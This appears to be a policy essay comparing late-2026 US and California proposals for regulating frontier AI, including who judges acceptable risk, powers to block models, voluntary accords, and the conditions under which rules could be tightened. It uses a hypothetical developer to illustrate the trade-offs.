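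The draft's sponsors made "acceptable" a defined term. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts to set the acceptable level. Larkfield could therefore no longer choose its own acceptance criterion, as it can under SB 53.

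CAISI would then have to settle the same questions about frequency, uncertainty and combined risk that Britain's HSE faced, but with worse data than HSE had. It could avoid them by defining "acceptable" so loosely that each verifier would interpret it differently, but that would leave the decisions to the verifiers. Trahan and Obernolte would give the agency $100 million a year, up from $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

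Bullock found a more basic defect. The agency could penalise Larkfield for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but the draft did not make clear what would happen if the verifier found the safeguards inadequate. Larkfield might release Heron despite the finding. Bullock reported that Trahan's office had signalled it might fix this.

Anthropic's version needs no official definition of "acceptable". An independent evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk report, covering its rigour, its redactions, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Readers could then compare this second opinion with the level of risk they would tolerate. This suits a legislature that cannot agree on a limit, since senators with different limits could use the same review. But Anthropic's version protects the public less, because a company could continue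 as before after a critical review.

California is moving towards evaluators whom the company does not choose. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which moved the deadline for the state's verifier criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. He also asked officials whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their laboratories. AB 1 would require this and have the state assign the evaluators, which would remove the main commercial reason for an auditor to be lenient. The bill would also require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not only before release.

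### Power to block a model

Anthropic set out several ways for an agency to block or deter unsafe models, and left policymakers to combine them. The agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. Officials can establish these procedural failures without deciding how much risk is tolerable.

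The agency could also act if the company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" with safeguards in place. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go to court, treat equally capable models alike, and never act on its own estimate of the risk.

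The last restriction would stop an official from blocking a company for political reasons. It would also leave the judgement about tolerable risk to whoever wrote the assessment, since Anthropic doesn't define "significant". Larkfield's staff would learn never to use that word in a report, because it could prevent a launch. The agency would then depend almost entirely on the outside evaluator, so this option would work only with good rules on who chooses and pays that person.

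An agency allowed to use its own judgement has to weigh risk against cost, even if it never publishes the calculation. Suppose that delaying Heron for 90 days would cost Larkfield and its customers $200 million, and that an attack would do $20 billion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. An agency willing to accept costs of up to ten times the expected benefit, the maximum suggested in HSE's old guidance, would order the delay for a reduction of as little as 0.1 points. Two officials who agreed that the delay would lower the chance by 0.5 points could therefore reach opposite decisions if they applied different limits.

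AB 1 would tie the power more closely to specific incidents by letting California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident. These could include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Officials need less agreement about how much risk is tolerable when a model is already attacking computers. But an order issued after an incident may come too late to prevent the worst harm.

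The federal government has already blocked models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. Bullock explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. By August the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. Opponents of a statutory power to block models therefore have to compare it with this informal one, which has no stated criteria and gives companies no clear way to appeal.

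### State standards and company standards

California's Government Operations Agency went furthest towards prescription in the recommendations it published on 18 November 2026. It proposed that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would also undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The agency's expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, in whose work on private regulators government also chooses the outcome.

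Officials still have to write the standards, and a "baseline" could be anything from a list of required documents to a test with a pass mark. Specialists disagree about test methods, which is a reason to start with required documents. Another proposal, for a verified way to shut a model down, is older. SB 1047 included a shutdown requirement when Newsom vetoed it, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor's September order revived parts of that bill.

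SB 27, a companion to AB 1, would go beyond risk assessment. It would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that companies use for frontier research and make them devote a minimum share to reducing risk. Companies could not evade these requirements with a lenient test, because the requirements don't depend on test results. But officials would have to decide how fast AI should advance, a much larger question than whether Heron is safe to release.

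The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also refers to "minimum" standards, but the companies write them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

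The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The government does not have to know anything about testing or decide how much risk is tolerable. Larkfield could meet every deadline with an undemanding standard and an auditor who had not started work. The deadlines are still useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has announced an auditor.

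### Where the proposals stand

In early December 2026 none of these proposals was binding law.

| Proposal | Who judges adequacy | Power to block a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed verifiers, applying a level that CAISI sets | No approval before release; courts could order a company to stop violations | Never introduced; its sponsors introduced a successor in July |
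| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators | Several options | A company's proposal |
| California's November report | Independent verifiers | Immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendations only |
| AB 1 | Evaluators whom the state assigns | Emergency orders | Introduced on 7 December |
| White House Accord | An auditor whom the company hires | None | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December |

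The successor to the federal draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

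AB 1 has better prospects. Mowshowitz reports that the state's attorney general is sponsoring it and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the November recommendations after taking office in January.

A federal law could still override it. The draft Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A national law can therefore loosen the rules for a company in California even as it tightens them for one in Texas. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far but judged that this clause made it harmful overall. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong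 as Anthropic's own framework. Trahan's office replies that state attorneys general would help enforce the national standard and that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject.

### The case for stopping at disclosure

In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 AEI report on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, John Bailey argues that legislators should begin with compulsory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Be It Enacted*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. But it argues that nobody knows when or how far these dangers will materialise, and that prescriptive rules on reducing them would probably cause more problems than they solved.

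The argument about speed is strong against a prescribed test, since a pass mark on ARC-AGI-3 would have gone out of date within months. It is much weaker against a rule that companies must state how many attempts they made, because that information will remain useful however capable models become. It hardly applies to incident reports, since lawmakers can require companies to report a loss of control without predicting how it will happen.

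The better objection to a power to block models is that it could harm innovation and competition. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that compulsory government approval would do this while adding little security. A long wait is harder on a small developer than on OpenAI. This is a good reason not to make every model wait for approval, but none of the five proposals would clearly require that. An emergency power that officials seldom use would do far less harm, though companies might still hesitate to invest if they could not predict when officials would use it.

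Bailey calls disclosure a starting point, so the dispute is partly about when to require more. Singer and colleagues, who want SB 53 to succeed, wrote that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". In 2025 Anthropic asked for transparency and warned against rigid government standards, but its later *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Companies rarely ask for a regulator that could stop their own products, although rules that cost only large developers money would also bind Anthropic's closest rivals.

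### The case that SB 53 is too weak for the whole country

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step for California but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. It identified four gaps. Nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their promises. The law sets no minimum standard for those promises, so a company could say that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The law is hard to update, and it provides no emergency response. If Larkfield discovered after release that Heron posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself would not require it to reduce that risk.

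The same text could be adequate as a California law but not as a federal one, because Congress is slower to update its laws. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could amend SB 53 within months, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when nearly everyone agrees on the change. A federal law therefore needs an agency that can revise which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report.

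States have since filled some of the gaps. Illinois will require audits, and New York has an agency that can make rules. But New York's legislators removed the ban on models posing an "unreasonable risk", which the group had held up as an example of the missing standard. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* said that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The claim was slightly too strong, because Anthropic had suggested, as an option, penalising companies whose safeguards left a significant risk. It was fair about American law, under which a company can comply by keeping its promises even if they are inadequate.

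None of this shows that stricter rules would have prevented a particular harm. The case for them rests on what SB 53 allows and on the record of companies weakening their own commitments. That record is good evidence that voluntary promises are fragile, but it doesn't establish which replacement would work.

### A test for tightening

A legislature can reduce arguments about timing by agreeing in advance on which facts would justify each step. People who disagree about the danger today may still agree on what would change their minds. The conditions below are suggestions, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation.

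| Step | Facts that would justify it | Who should decide | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality for documents | Reviewers cannot find the test conditions, result and threshold in two of ten developers' reports | An agency, after public comment | The agency repeals any item that readers do not use |
| Required risk categories | An incident or a test result reveals a danger that other developers' frameworks omit | The legislature, on the agency's advice | The category lapses after three years unless legislators renew it |
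| Outside judgement of adequacy | Evaluators with full access find serious problems that companies did not report, and enough independent evaluators exist | The legislature sets the acceptance criterion; evaluators apply it | The duty lapses after three years unless legislators renew it |
| Power to block a model | A developer fails to contain an incident, or releases a model past its own threshold without the promised safeguards | The legislature grants the power; the agency orders a short delay; a court decides whether to extend it | Each order expires after 30 days without a court's approval |
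| Prescribed test | Several laboratories test the same model and get similar results, and specialists agree that the test reflects the real danger | The legislature sets the tolerable risk; the agency chooses the test and derives the pass mark | The test expires after six months unless the agency renews it |

Officials can observe all these facts before a catastrophe, but some only if companies report incidents and describe their tests properly. A legislature therefore has good reason to require better documents and wider incident reporting first. The attack on Hugging Face already meets the condition for wider incident reporting, because the public learned about a serious loss of control that no one was sure the law required the company to report. Specialists still disagree about biological testing methods, so the condition for prescribing a biological test is not met.

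The table divides decisions by whether they depend on values or expertise. Elected legislators choose which harms count and how much risk is tolerable, because voters can remove them from office. An agency handles details that change quickly, and a court reviews any order that could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies should supply evidence for every decision but make none of them, because they bear only a fraction of the harm if a decision is wrong.

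Requiring a fact before each step is itself risky, because the first clear fact might be a disaster. The power to block is therefore worth enacting early and leaving unused until its condition is met. Legislators could then debate the condition calmly, and officials would not have to improvise with export controls when a dangerous model appeared.

Legislators also need evidence before they reverse a rule. Whether the rule still uncovers problems is better evidence than three years without incidents, which might mean either that the rule was unnecessary or that it worked. Suppose the state's evaluators review ten developers twice a year and count the reviews that reveal a serious problem the company had not reported. If they find none in the first year, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 14 per cent, using the same formula as for Heron's failed attempts. After three years and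 60 reviews without such a finding, the bound falls to 4.9 per cent, or somewhat more in practice, because repeated reviews of one company are not independent. Legislators voting on whether to renew the rule would then know roughly how often, at most, to expect a review to find such a problem, and could compare that with what the reviews cost.
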